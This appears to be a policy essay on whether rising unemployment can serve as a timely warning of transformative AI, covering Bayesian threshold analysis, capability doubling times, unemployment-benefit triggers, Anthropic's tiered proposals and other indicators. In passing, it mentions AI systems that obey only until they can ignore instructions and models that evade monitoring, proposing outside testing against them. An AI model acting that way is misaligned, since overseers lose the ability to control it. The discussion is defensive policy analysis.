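There may be no correct way to divide job losses between AI and a recession. Suppose a company with 100 clerks would dismiss 10 in a recession without AI, and none in a good year with AI, because reorganising is too much trouble while business is strong. With both AI and a recession, it dismisses 30. It would have kept all 30 without the recession and 20 of them without AI. The recession therefore accounts for 30 losses and AI for 20, which adds up to more than the 30 jobs lost because 20 of them depended on both causes. Such cases would be common if employers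 do much of their automating in slumps, as some economists think they did before earlier jobless recoveries.

The clearest sign would be whether the clerks' jobs came back after sales recovered. It can take a long time to find out, as it did after the 2001 recession.

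## Setting a threshold: what 5, 10 and 25 percent would reveal

Unemployment can rise for many reasons, so a threshold is useful only if the rate is more likely to cross it when AI is transforming the economy than when it isn't. Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It shows how much more likely we should think an AI transformation is if unemployment crosses the threshold, and how much less likely if unemployment stays below it.

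### Bayes' rule in 10,000 futures

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that, within four years, AI will put the economy on a path to changes at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. Suppose also that unemployment would reach 25 percent on 5 percent of these transformative paths and on 0.2 percent of all others, where the cause might be a financial collapse. These numbers are illustrative.

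Suppose there are 10,000 possible versions of the next four years, and AI is transformative in 3,000 of them. Unemployment reaches 25 percent in 150 of those 3,000 and in 14 of the other 7,000. If unemployment does reach 25 percent, we are in one of these 164 versions, and AI is transformative in 150 of them, or 91 percent. If it doesn't, 9,836 versions remain, and AI is transformative in 2,850 of them, or 29 percent.

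As a formula,

probability after an alarm = p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the starting probability, h is the chance of an alarm on a transformative path, and f is the chance of an alarm on any other path. To get the probability after silence, replace h with 1 − h and f with 1 − f.

| Threshold | Alarm on a transformative path (h) | Alarm on any other path (f) | Chance of any alarm | Estimate after an alarm | Estimate after silence |
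|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 60% | 66% | 36% | 18% |
| 10% | 35% | 5% | 14% | 75% | 23% |
| 25% | 5% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 91% | 29% |

With these inputs, an alarm at 25 percent would be strong evidence, but there is less than a 2 percent chance of getting one. If four years pass without an alarm, the estimate falls only from 30 to 29 percent, because 95 percent of transformative paths never reach the threshold. Even if false alarms were eliminated, it would fall only to 28.9 percent.

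Anyone who thinks a precaution is worth taking at 30 percent should therefore take it now, since the case for it will hardly change if the 25 percent alarm doesn't go off. The alarm matters only for measures so drastic that they make sense at 91 percent but not at 30. Even the 91 percent figure is the probability that AI is transforming the economy, not that it is dangerous.

### Which conclusions survive other inputs

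The starting probability of 30 percent may be too high. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a median probability of 10 percent, and a separate panel of economists, who answered in February and early March 2026, gave it 20 percent. Rapid progress in capabilities also does not guarantee a transformed economy. However, both surveys came before the discoveries of late 2026.

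The false-alarm rates are even less certain. The monthly US unemployment rate has reached 10 percent in three episodes since 1948, and about 17 percent of four-year periods include at least one of them, more than three times the illustrative 5 percent. For 25 percent, the only precedent since 1900 is 1933, which falls in about 3 percent of four-year periods. Deposit insurance and more active central banks have probably made a second Depression less likely, but one event is too little evidence to show that the false-alarm rate is 0.2 percent rather than 1 or 2 percent.

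| Inputs | 10% threshold: after an alarm | 10% threshold: after silence | 25% threshold: after an alarm | 25% threshold: after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 75% | 23% | 91% | 29% |
| Starting probability of 10% | 44% | 7% | 74% | 10% |
| Starting probability of 60% | 91% | 51% | 97% | 59% |
| False alarms as often as in the past (17% and 3%) | 47% | 25% | 42% | 30% |

The 91 percent figure does not hold if false alarms are as frequent as they have been historically. In that case, unemployment reaching 25 percent does not show whether the alarm is false, and it is no better as evidence than an alarm at 10 percent. In practice, people would also know whether banks were failing or a pandemic had closed the shops, which would help them recognise a false alarm, but they would then be relying on that knowledge as well as on the threshold.

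With every change in the table, unemployment staying below 25 percent remains weak evidence against transformative AI. It would be strong evidence only if most transformative paths led to 25 percent unemployment. If half of them did, staying below that level would lower the estimate from 30 to 18 percent. The forecasts and most of the models suggest that far fewer than half would reach it by 2030. Even the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues peaks at about 15 percent when wages hardly adjust.

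Unemployment staying below 10 percent may be nearly as uninformative. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues gives only a one-in-ten chance that unemployment will exceed 9.9 percent in 2030. The corresponding figure is 10.8 percent for AI experts and 11 percent for superforecasters. If unemployment therefore has a 10 percent chance of reaching the threshold on a transformative path and, say, a 2 percent chance otherwise, staying below it lowers the estimated probability of a transformative path only from 30 to 28 percent. These forecasts are for a single date, and the chance of reaching 10 percent at some point in four years is higher, but the illustrative 35 percent still looks generous.

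### How much AI improves before the alarm

A threshold also has to provide a warning in time, because AI keeps improving while employers adopt it, statisticians measure the results and politicians debate them.

One measure of this improvement is the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates how long a human expert would take on each of its tasks, most of which involve software. It then fits a curve to each model's results, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The usual headline figure is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) estimated that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Zhao (赵) reported McCrory's range of four to seven months, which allows for faster progress.

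The calculation below starts when companies can first buy an AI able to replace many workers. It makes these assumptions:

- Employers take 12 months to start cutting jobs heavily. This is very fast compared with the decades that earlier general-purpose technologies took to spread.
- Unemployment then rises from 4.0 percent as quickly as it did after 1929, by 5.5 points a year.
- Publication takes two months, because the figures come out three weeks after the survey week and a three-month average lags behind a steady rise by another month.
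- Attribution takes 12 months at 5 percent, six at 10 and three at 25, since a larger rise is easier to explain.
- Governments take six months to agree on a response and start it.

| | 5% threshold | 10% threshold | 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months for employers to adopt the AI | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Months for unemployment to reach the threshold | 2 | 13 | 46 |
| **Months until the threshold is crossed** | **14** | **25** | **58** |
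| Months for publication | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Months for attribution | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Months for a political response | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Months until the response starts** | **34** | **39** | **69** |
| Doublings before the crossing | 2.0–3.5 | 3.6–6.3 | 8.3–14.5 |
| Doublings before the response | 4.9–8.5 | 5.6–9.8 | 9.9–17.3 |

By the time unemployment reached 25 percent, AI could complete tasks at least 300 times as long as when the process began. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks about 17 hours long in April 2026. A task 300 times as long would take between two and three years of full-time work. At 10 percent unemployment, the same calculation gives tasks of about five weeks to eight months.

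Waiting for unemployment to reach 25 percent instead of 10 takes another 33 months, or roughly five to eight doublings. With the illustrative inputs, the wait raises the estimated probability that AI is transformative from 75 to 91 percent. For anyone worried about a runaway acceleration of AI research, that gain is too small to justify the delay, because the acceleration could happen well within 33 months.

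The rate crosses a 5 percent threshold 11 months before it reaches 10 percent, but the response starts only five months earlier, because a small rise takes longer to explain. Anthropic notes that the pandemic's job losses had an obvious cause, while the effects of the internet and trade with China were much harder to separate from everything else. The best-known study of how Chinese imports affected American workers appeared in 2013, 12 years after China joined the World Trade Organization, so allowing a year to explain a small rise may be optimistic.

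A political response could take more or less than six months. In March 2020 Congress passed a huge relief law before the official unemployment rate had shown the damage. But many states then took months to implement emergency benefit extensions, as Anthropic points out in its policy framework, even though unemployment insurance had existed since the 1930s. A government that wanted to restrict AI might have to create both the law and the agency to enforce it.

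The speed of the job losses matters more than any of these delays. If AI eliminated office jobs as fast as the pandemic eliminated restaurant jobs, unemployment could rise from 4 to 25 percent in about four months, with only two to four doublings before it got there. That seems unlikely, because a company can close overnight but needs time to reorganise its work around AI. At the speed of Spain's crisis, about three percentage points a year, unemployment would take seven years to reach 25 percent after the cuts began.

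### What a doubling means

Estimates of task length are rough, especially for the best models. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. The 17-hour figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours. Progress could also slow. If task length took a year to double, it would double fewer than five times before unemployment reached 25 percent, though the tasks would still become nearly 30 times as long.

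Recent errors, however, have been underestimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forum post from March 2026, describes its author's earlier prediction that task length would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released in February had already reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after its predecessor reached about five.

Reliability matters as well as task length. According to Metavert's figures, the tasks recent models complete 80 percent of the time are only a tenth to a quarter as long as those they complete half the time. That gap equals two to three doublings in task length, or roughly eight months to two years of progress. Employers usually need the higher reliability, while criminals can often try again after a failure. AI could therefore become useful for some crimes a year or so before it can replace people doing comparable lawful work.

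Some evidence is more encouraging for labour policy. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to grade AI's answers on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from ordinary jobs. AI's success rate on tasks that take a person about 90 minutes rose from roughly 60 percent in spring 2024 to over 70 percent by autumn 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. The researchers conclude that AI is unlikely to overtake people suddenly across large groups of tasks, so governments still have time to prepare.

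They also estimate a doubling time of only 2.7 months, but a doubling means much less in their data because doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points. Many doublings can therefore amount to fairly modest progress in ordinary office work. This is good news for anyone planning retraining or benefits, but gradual improvement in office work doesn't rule out a dangerous advance in something like hacking.

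### What 5 percent would show

At 5 percent unemployment, about 1.7 million more Americans would be unemployed than in November 2026. That would be a good reason to check whether workers in jobs exposed to AI were doing worse than others, but it would be very weak evidence about AI. More than 90 percent of four-year periods since 1948 have included a month with unemployment at 5 percent or higher. Economists' median forecast for 2030, taking every possibility for AI into account, is also 5.0 percent, so unemployment could reach this threshold even if the economy did what they expect.

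The alarm could also fail to go off during a major change, as in the substantial scenario from Korinek and colleagues, where unemployment stays just below 5 percent.

Fortune (2026) noted that the latest unemployment rate was 4.3 percent when Anthropic published its tiers in June 2026. An ordinary slowdown could have raised it to the first tier within months. Such a false alarm would do little harm, because Anthropic fills that tier with measures it considers worthwhile in almost any scenario. But for the same reason, those measures don't need to wait for unemployment to reach the threshold. Anthropic wants savings accounts, for instance, to start before disruption is visible so that they have time to grow.

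### What 10 percent would show

At 10 percent, about 17 million Americans would be unemployed, and many would need help whatever the cause. That rate would be much better evidence of a serious shock than of transformative AI, because past recessions have produced it without AI. If recessions continue to produce it as often as before, the estimate of 75 percent falls to 47 percent.

A rise this large would at least be easier to explain than a small one, although a recession at the same time could hide part of AI's effect.

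If AI pushed unemployment to 10 percent, the transformation would already be well advanced. In the extreme scenario, unemployment probably doesn't reach that level until 2029, and with flexible pay it never does.

Unemployment of 10 percent, the bottom of Amodei's 10–20 percent forecast, would support him only if AI had caused the rise, though some people would take the figure alone as proof that he was right. Fortune reports that by May 2026 Amodei had moderated his position and was describing automation as something that multiplies what people produce.

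### What 25 percent would show

A rate of 25 percent would mean about 43 million unemployed Americans, compared with 6.9 million in November 2026. It would show that demand for workers had fallen much faster than people could move to other jobs, and it would almost certainly bring political upheaval. Greece's socialist party, Pasok, won 44 percent of the vote in 2009 and 13 percent in May 2012, when unemployment was approaching 25 percent. A government facing unemployment that high might be desperate to act on AI but would have very little time to decide how.

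A single unemployment reading, however high, wouldn't show the cause or whether the jobs were gone for good. Unemployment in Spain and Greece passed 25 percent because of debt and collapsing spending, and most of the jobs lost in early 2020 soon came back. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock from "an enduring restructuring", and warns that some policies that help in the first could make the second worse.

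Even if AI had clearly caused the job losses, the unemployment rate would be weak evidence of how capable the best systems are. Employers might be using cheap, merely adequate AI while a developer kept a far more capable system to itself. The rate also wouldn't show whether AI had automated AI research, because there are too few AI researchers to affect it.

The rate would also not show whether people could control the AI. A system that always follows instructions and one that follows them only until it has a chance to ignore them could replace the same accountants. Governments would need to test the systems directly to find out which kind they had.

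### The case for a high threshold

A high threshold does have advantages. An alarm at 5 percent would have sounded in almost every decade since the Second World War, and people would have learned to ignore it. An alarm at 25 percent would have given no false alarms in that time, and sampling error or a change in survey method couldn't plausibly trigger it. Governments might be willing to promise drastic measures in advance if only a catastrophe would activate them.

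People would also understand a 25 percent threshold, because the unemployment rate is familiar and US unemployment reached about that level in the Great Depression. Opponents of AI regulation could dispute a capability test or an index of automation for years, but they would find it much harder to deny that something unusual was happening if 43 million people were unemployed.

This is a good argument for having 25 percent as a last-resort threshold, especially for income support. The threshold is nearly useless for detection, because a second Depression would be obvious without an official indicator. Its value would come from getting politicians to agree beforehand on what they would do. It doesn't help with dangers that arrive years earlier, or with the great majority of transformative paths, in which unemployment never reaches 25 percent.

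### Better rules than a level alone

A rule based on the speed of the rise gives earlier warning. Suppose the alarm goes off when unemployment has risen by two points within a year. In the extreme scenario the rate rises by an average of about 2.3 points a year, so from 4.0 percent this alarm would sound after about ten months of rising unemployment, against 31 months for a 10 percent threshold. That saves three to five doublings. (The Sahm rule works in the same way but reacts to smaller rises.)

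The speed of a rise in unemployment doesn't help identify its cause, though. Unemployment also rose by about 2.3 points a year between May 2007 and October 2009, because of a housing crash and a banking crisis. The pandemic caused the fastest rise on record.

Requiring the rate to stay high removes many false alarms. Since 1948, US unemployment has been at or above 10 percent for ten months in 1982–83, one month in 2009 and four months in 2020. If the alarm requires six months in a row, only the 1982–83 period sets it off, and the share of four-year periods with a false alarm falls from about 17 to 6 percent. But the requirement also delays the alarm by six months, during which the length of tasks AI can complete might double. That delay seems acceptable before adopting an expensive or permanent policy, but not before sending out emergency benefits.

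The most useful addition is output, which is normally weak when unemployment is high and rising but could grow quickly if AI were doing the work. A joint rule could require all of the following:

- unemployment is at least 8 percent;
- unemployment is higher than it was a year earlier;
- output has grown by more than 4 percent over the same year.

The second condition matters because output also grows quickly when an economy recovers from a slump. In 1934 the American economy grew very fast while about a fifth of the labour force was unemployed, but unemployment was falling. No year since the monthly survey began has met all three conditions, but the extreme scenario would easily meet them by 2030.

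Suppose, again for illustration, that this alarm would go off on 25 percent of transformative paths and 0.5 percent of others. An alarm would raise the estimate from 30 to 96 percent, and the absence of an alarm would lower it to 24 percent. Under these assumptions, the joint rule beats a 25 percent threshold in both respects, and it can warn when unemployment is only 8 percent.

The rule would still miss a lot. Economists' median forecasts for 2030 under rapid AI progress are 6 percent unemployment and 3.3 percent annual growth, which meet neither the first condition nor the third. The rule would also miss AI that replaces many people without doing the work much better or more cheaply. In an example from Korinek and colleagues, labour income falls by more than 4 percent of GDP while total output is only about 7 percent higher by 2030. Missing this might be acceptable in a warning about powerful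 AI but would be a serious fault in a trigger for benefits.

Output figures have their own problems, because they are quarterly, the first estimate comes out about a month after the quarter ends, and statisticians revise it later. Adding a fall in labour's share of income as another condition would also need care, because the share was already at a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, as Brown (2026) reported in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. Unemployment was close to 4 percent at the time.

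The joint rule is most likely to fail if the job losses themselves cause a recession. Output might then stop growing even though AI had made the economy capable of producing far more. The figures would look like those of an ordinary recession, so the rule would not trigger a warning.

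## Attaching a response and adding better indicators

A government that adopts the joint rule on unemployment and output could still spend a year arguing about what to do once the rule's conditions are met. To avoid that, it can pass a law in advance that starts a specific response when a statistic reaches a set level. The United States has had a trigger like this for unemployment benefits since 1970, and its faults are a good guide to what could go wrong with one for AI.

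### How Extended Benefits starts and stops

Regular unemployment insurance lasts up to 26 weeks in most states. The Extended Benefits programme adds 13 weeks, or sometimes 20, where unemployment is high. Its basic trigger uses benefit records instead of the household survey:

insured unemployment rate = people claiming regular benefits ÷ workers the insurance covers.

The Hawaii Department of Labor and Industrial Relations explains the rule in plain terms. A state must pay the extra 13 weeks when its insured rate over the past 13 weeks is at least 5 percent and at least 120 percent of the average for the same weeks in the two previous years. It stops when either condition fails. States can also choose to add two other triggers:

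- an insured rate of at least 6 percent, whatever happened in earlier years;
- a three-month average of the ordinary unemployment rate that is at least 6.5 percent, and at least 110 percent of its level in the same months of either of the two previous years. At 8 percent, the extension becomes 20 weeks.

According to an undated count in TalkPoverty's *What are extended benefits*, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had chosen the first of these, but only 11 states had chosen the second.

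The comparison with earlier years, called the look-back, cuts off extra benefits when unemployment stays high. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2011* (2011) lists Arizona's unemployment rate in October 2011 as 9.3 percent. That was slightly lower than in the two previous years, and the state's extra weeks of benefits had ended in June. Alabama, at 9.9 percent, was still paying 20 extra weeks because it had adopted a temporary option to look back three years, when its rate was half as high. Arizona's rate was 155 percent of its level three years earlier, so Arizona would have passed the same test.

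This would be a serious fault if AI caused lasting unemployment. If the rate rose to 12 percent and stayed there, the look-back would end the extra benefits after about two years, even though jobs would be no easier to find.

Another problem with the insured rate is that it leaves out people who have used up their regular benefits. In mid-November 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020), Arizona had an insured rate of 5.7 percent and was paying 13 extra weeks of benefits. Five weeks later, the department listed the state's insured rate as 4.16 percent and its extended benefits as over, although its ordinary unemployment rate was still 7.4 percent. Alaska was still paying extended benefits with a lower ordinary rate of 7.0 percent.

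Long job searches make this much worse. Suppose AI lengthened the average search to three years and unemployment settled at 25 percent, as in the earlier calculation. Only about 16 percent of unemployed people would have been out of work for less than six months. Even if all of them claimed benefits, the insured rate would be about 5 percent, and if half of them did, it would be below 3 percent. The main federal trigger for helping unemployed people could therefore stay off even with unemployment about as high as in the Great Depression.

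Money also delays the programme. States and the federal government usually split the cost equally (National Employment Law Project [NELP], 2015), so during the 2007–09 recession states used a separate federal emergency programme first. In the pandemic, Extended Benefits started in every state except South Dakota. But by March 2021 it was shutting off in many states while millions of people still couldn't find work (People's Policy Project, 2021).

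### What Anthropic would do at each tier

Anthropic wants to reform the Extended Benefits trigger so that it works automatically and in the same way in every state. Anthropic puts this proposal in its second tier, at about 10 percent unemployment, but a better trigger would have to be law before unemployment got that high.

In the first tier, at about 5 percent unemployment, the main proposal is an investment account for every American. The federal government already opens such accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend them first to young adults and workers in exposed jobs, who could withdraw money to retrain or move. The accounts can hold only index funds, but Anthropic would also allow shares in AI companies.

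The first tier also includes wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. American evidence suggests that it could pay for itself through lower benefit spending and higher tax revenue, but Canadian and German trials were less encouraging. Companies that kept workers and moved them into substantially different roles would get tax credits for several years.

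The second tier would add monthly payments for people who have used up their benefits and for new entrants who have searched for some time without finding a job. The payments to new entrants are probably the most useful part, because ordinary unemployment insurance excludes the graduates whom a hiring freeze hurts first.

At this level, Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives for companies "that manage the pace of displacement". It insists that they apply to every firm, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals. Anthropic doesn't specify the rules. One version might limit a company to cutting 5 percent of its staff a year, so an insurer with 1,000 clerks could dismiss 50 in the first year instead of 500. The law would have to define which dismissals count as AI displacement, and employers would have an incentive to give another cause. Applying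 the limit to all dismissals would avoid that problem but also stop a failing company from shrinking quickly.

The third tier is much vaguer. Anthropic suggests income support that lasts for years and gradually moves towards the same amount for everyone, since it becomes hard to justify paying people according to a job they lost long ago. The money could come from sources such as higher capital gains taxes and levies on AI use, and be distributed through means such as basic income and public investment funds. The company says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario.

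Anthropic expects to phase out some of the earlier measures if unemployment moves towards the third tier. A retention credit, for example, helps if demand for workers will recover, but it ties income more closely to having a job, which is unhelpful if many people will never have one again.

### Slowing job losses, deployment or development

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) divides the possible responses into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Brakes limit automation to gain time, steers influence what employers and workers choose, buffers are safety-net programmes, and shifts are larger changes such as a shorter working week or public ownership of some AI wealth. Brakes are the closest of the four to Anthropic's rules on displacement, but the paper's brakes apply to particular jobs and don't require high unemployment to take effect. Illinois, for instance, passed laws in 2025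 against using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals.

Brookings specifies that brakes should slow the automation of labour, not the adoption of AI in general. A hospital could use AI to check scans as long as a radiologist still made the diagnosis. This requirement may protect the radiologist and sometimes the patient, but it does not limit what the next model can do.

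Dario Amodei's recent proposals are partly about that second problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) listed economic disruption among the risks of AI and called for slower improvement in the models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation, none of which depends on the unemployment rate: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

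On December 7, Amodei said that AI deployment might have to slow down because of the risk to employment, according to 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), a brief from a Chinese financial news service. He opposed a pause by the American industry alone. He said a worldwide pause that countries could verify was very unlikely but worth trying for. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that China would have to take part.

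Slowing deployment affects an unemployment alarm very differently from slowing development. If companies had to introduce AI gradually while developers kept improving it, unemployment would rise more slowly but capabilities would not, so job figures would lag further behind what AI can do. Slower deployment may well be right for workers, but it would make unemployment an even later warning of dangerous AI.

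### Objections to the trigger

Anthropic sells the technology whose effects its trigger is supposed to limit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. A market that large would presumably include much of what employers now pay people. Under its tiers, Anthropic could sell AI that replaces workers without any limit on displacement until about 17 million Americans were unemployed.

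The suspicion is reasonable, but it is a stronger reason to let someone else choose the threshold than to reject unemployment as the indicator. Anthropic doesn't compile the unemployment rate and can't easily manipulate it, whereas it has a great deal of control over tests of its own models. Amodei himself has said he is "deeply uncomfortable" with AI leaders making these decisions (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Congress could keep the indicator and set the levels after hearing from unions and employers.

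Another objection is that relief would come too late. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends making unemployment benefits larger, longer and more widely available now, whatever the reason for the job loss. It also warns that it would be hard to decide who qualifies for a separate programme for AI job losses. A dismissed clerk would have to prove that AI took her job, which economists with millions of payroll records still struggle to do. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* likewise argues that uncertainty about AI is no reason to delay help.

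A national trigger can also miss severe local damage. If unemployment rose from 4 to 15 percent in cities with a twentieth of the country's labour force, the national rate would rise by only about half a percentage point and stay below Anthropic's lowest tier. State or city triggers would detect such damage better, though smaller survey samples would make them noisier.

The objections so far assume that the trigger is meant to help workers. If the aim is to prevent a disaster, helping workers would be the wrong response even if it were perfectly timed. Limits on dismissals don't stop a criminal from using a model to break into a bank, and they don't apply to a model that a developer hasn't released. Anthropic keeps its safety proposals separate, but politicians might choose a labour trigger because it's easier to explain, and then treat low unemployment as a reason not to regulate AI.

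### How the response changes the reading

A trigger can also stop working because of the policies it starts. Suppose 6.9 million Americans are unemployed, as in November 2026, and AI then makes the work of 5 million others unnecessary.

| Government response | What happens to the 5 million jobs' worth of lost work | Unemployment rate | Where the loss would still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 million people look for work | 6.9% | Unemployment rate |
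| Retention subsidies | Companies keep 5 million people they don't need | 4.0% | Subsidy claims |
| Short-time work | 25 million people work four days instead of five | 4.0% | Average hours, U-6 |
| Public jobs | The government hires 5 million people | 4.0% | Private employment |
| Early retirement | 5 million older people leave the labour force | 4.1% | Participation at ages 55–64 |

Germany's economy shrank by about 5 percent in 2009, but unemployment barely rose, partly because of short-time work, in which employers cut hours and the government made up some of the lost pay. About 1.5 million people were on the scheme at its peak. It was a success, since most of the work came back. Work lost to AI might not come back, but the unemployment rate would look the same in either case for as long as the subsidies lasted.

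AI's effects are hardest to detect under retention subsidies. If a company keeps people with little to do, output per worker doesn't rise much, so the subsidy hides AI's effect on productivity as well as on jobs.

A statistical agency could correct for this by publishing a second rate:

adjusted rate = (unemployed + people in support schemes) ÷ (labour force + subsidised early retirees).

If short-time work is counted as the equivalent number of full-time jobs, this measure gives 6.9 percent in every row of the table. It would overstate the damage in practice, because some subsidised workers would have kept their jobs anyway, but it would be much harder to lower without creating real work. The Extended Benefits programme already does something similar, since the worksheet in the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Reports Handbook No. 401* includes short-time compensation in the total for insured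 unemployment.

Employers would also react before unemployment reached the threshold. If they expected limits on dismissals at 10 percent unemployment, some would rush to dismiss people at 9 percent, and others would avoid hiring people they might be unable to dismiss later. If the limits brought the rate below 10 percent and then ended, the postponed layoffs could happen all at once. A law should therefore phase such limits out slowly and use the adjusted rate to decide when.

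### Indicators closer to AI progress

Several other indicators skip some or all of the steps between a new AI capability and someone losing a job.

| Indicator | What it measures | Who publishes it | Timing compared with unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Share of real freelance projects AI completes acceptably | Its research team; developers report their own scores | Should lead |
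| AI research speed-up | How much faster AI research goes with AI's help | Developers and outside researchers, irregularly | Should lead by the most |
| Firms' use of AI | Share of businesses using AI | Census Bureau, every two weeks | Should lead |
| Output and productivity | Total production, and production per hour of work | Bureau of Economic Analysis and BLS, quarterly | About the same time, or earlier |
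| Labour share | Share of income paid to workers | BLS, quarterly | Could lead or lag |
| Long-term real interest rate | Return on long-term bonds after inflation | US Treasury, daily | Should lead by years, if investors are right |

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on about 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. An agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether a client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent each for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

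The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while US unemployment fell. The index could be an early indicator if employers are slow to adopt AI, or a misleading one if AI never puts many people out of work. It leaves out much of ordinary employment, such as working in a team, dealing with a difficult customer or remembering what happened last month. With so few projects, the sampling error is about six percentage points either way, so a small rise may mean nothing. The index will also stop being useful when models' success rates get close to 100 percent.

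**AI research speed-up.** For a runaway acceleration of AI research, this is the quantity that matters. If AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast, and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ k).

If AI does 60 percent of a laboratory's work ten times as fast, research speeds up about 2.2 times. If it does 90 percent, research speeds up about 5.3 times, so even a small remainder of human work substantially limits the speedup.

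Researchers' own impressions are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on real programming tasks. Experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI has improved enormously since then, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the experiment is still a reason to distrust impressions. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. Outsiders can't check such estimates properly unless AI companies let them see internal records. The companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate the speed-up to investors and perhaps to understate it to regulators.

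**Firms' use of AI.** In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they use AI. The survey represents small firms better than a private poll does, and it shows which industries are adopting AI before any jobs disappear. But it counts a shop that uses a chatbot to write one advert the same as a bank that hands over its customer service to AI. The Bureau also broadened its question in late 2025, so later figures aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

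Surveys of large companies have a different problem, because the answers depend on what each manager means by "scaling up" AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Urges Slower Frontier AI as Adoption Outpaces Earnings Gains* (2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which 44 percent said their organisations were scaling up AI and 37 percent reported a positive effect on earnings. Spending on AI and the number of hours it works without supervision would be better measures, and the government could require large companies to report both.

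**Output and productivity.** In the substantial scenario from Korinek and colleagues, fast growth would reveal a transformation that did not show up in unemployment. But growth can also mislead. Building data centres raises output even if the AI in them turns out to be useless. Reorganising a company around AI takes staff time before it brings benefits, so measured productivity can be weak just as a major change is starting.

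If AI does more of the work, the labour share, which is the fraction of income that goes to workers, should fall as more income goes to the owners of AI and other capital. This would happen even if everyone kept a job at lower pay, so the labour share could help detect a gradual loss of workers' bargaining power. But it also falls when profits rise for other reasons, and statisticians have to estimate how much of self-employed people's income is pay and how much is profit. The labour share has drifted down for decades, so a new low would not by itself be evidence of transformative AI.

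**Long-term interest rates.** Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed this indicator in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now. People who expect AI to kill everyone have less reason too. In both cases borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings, so interest rates should rise. A simple version of the theory is

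real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction,

where γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1 percent, growth of 2 percent and γ equal to 1, the rate is 3 percent. If everyone knew that growth would rise to 10 percent a year in ten years' time, the 30-year rate would be about 8.3 percent today. Chow and his coauthors argued in 2023 that rates were far too low for investors to be expecting anything like this.

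Interest rates are a much weaker signal when investors are unsure whether a boom will come. A bond is worth most to its owner in futures where they are still fairly poor, so those futures count for more in its price. In the same example, a 10 percent chance of the boom raises the 30-year rate from 3.0 to only about 3.3 percent, and a 50 percent chance raises it to only 4.7 percent. A 10 percent chance of extinction within 30 years gives a rate of about 3.4 percent, so we can't tell from the rate whether investors expect a boom or extinction.

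Interest rates often change by a few tenths of a point for other reasons. The rate on 30-year inflation-protected US bonds rose from below zero in 2021 to around 2.5 percent in 2025, largely because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. Government deficits and borrowing for data centres also push rates up, while people who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. Investors may also be wrong about AI. A sharp rise without an obvious cause would deserve attention, but low rates are only weak evidence against dangerous AI progress.

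### A monitoring plan

The plan below gives each danger its own indicator and response, and uses unemployment as an indicator only where it is part of the danger. The levels are illustrative. An independent public body with a legal right to see developers' internal data should run the plan and publish the thresholds in advance.

| Purpose | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent misuse and loss of control | Outside tests of each new model, before wide internal use and again before release | The model could give a criminal serious help, or it evades monitoring | Restrict access until safeguards pass a new test |
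| 2. Prevent a runaway acceleration | Audited estimate of the AI research speed-up, every quarter | Research goes twice as fast with AI | Require a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one |
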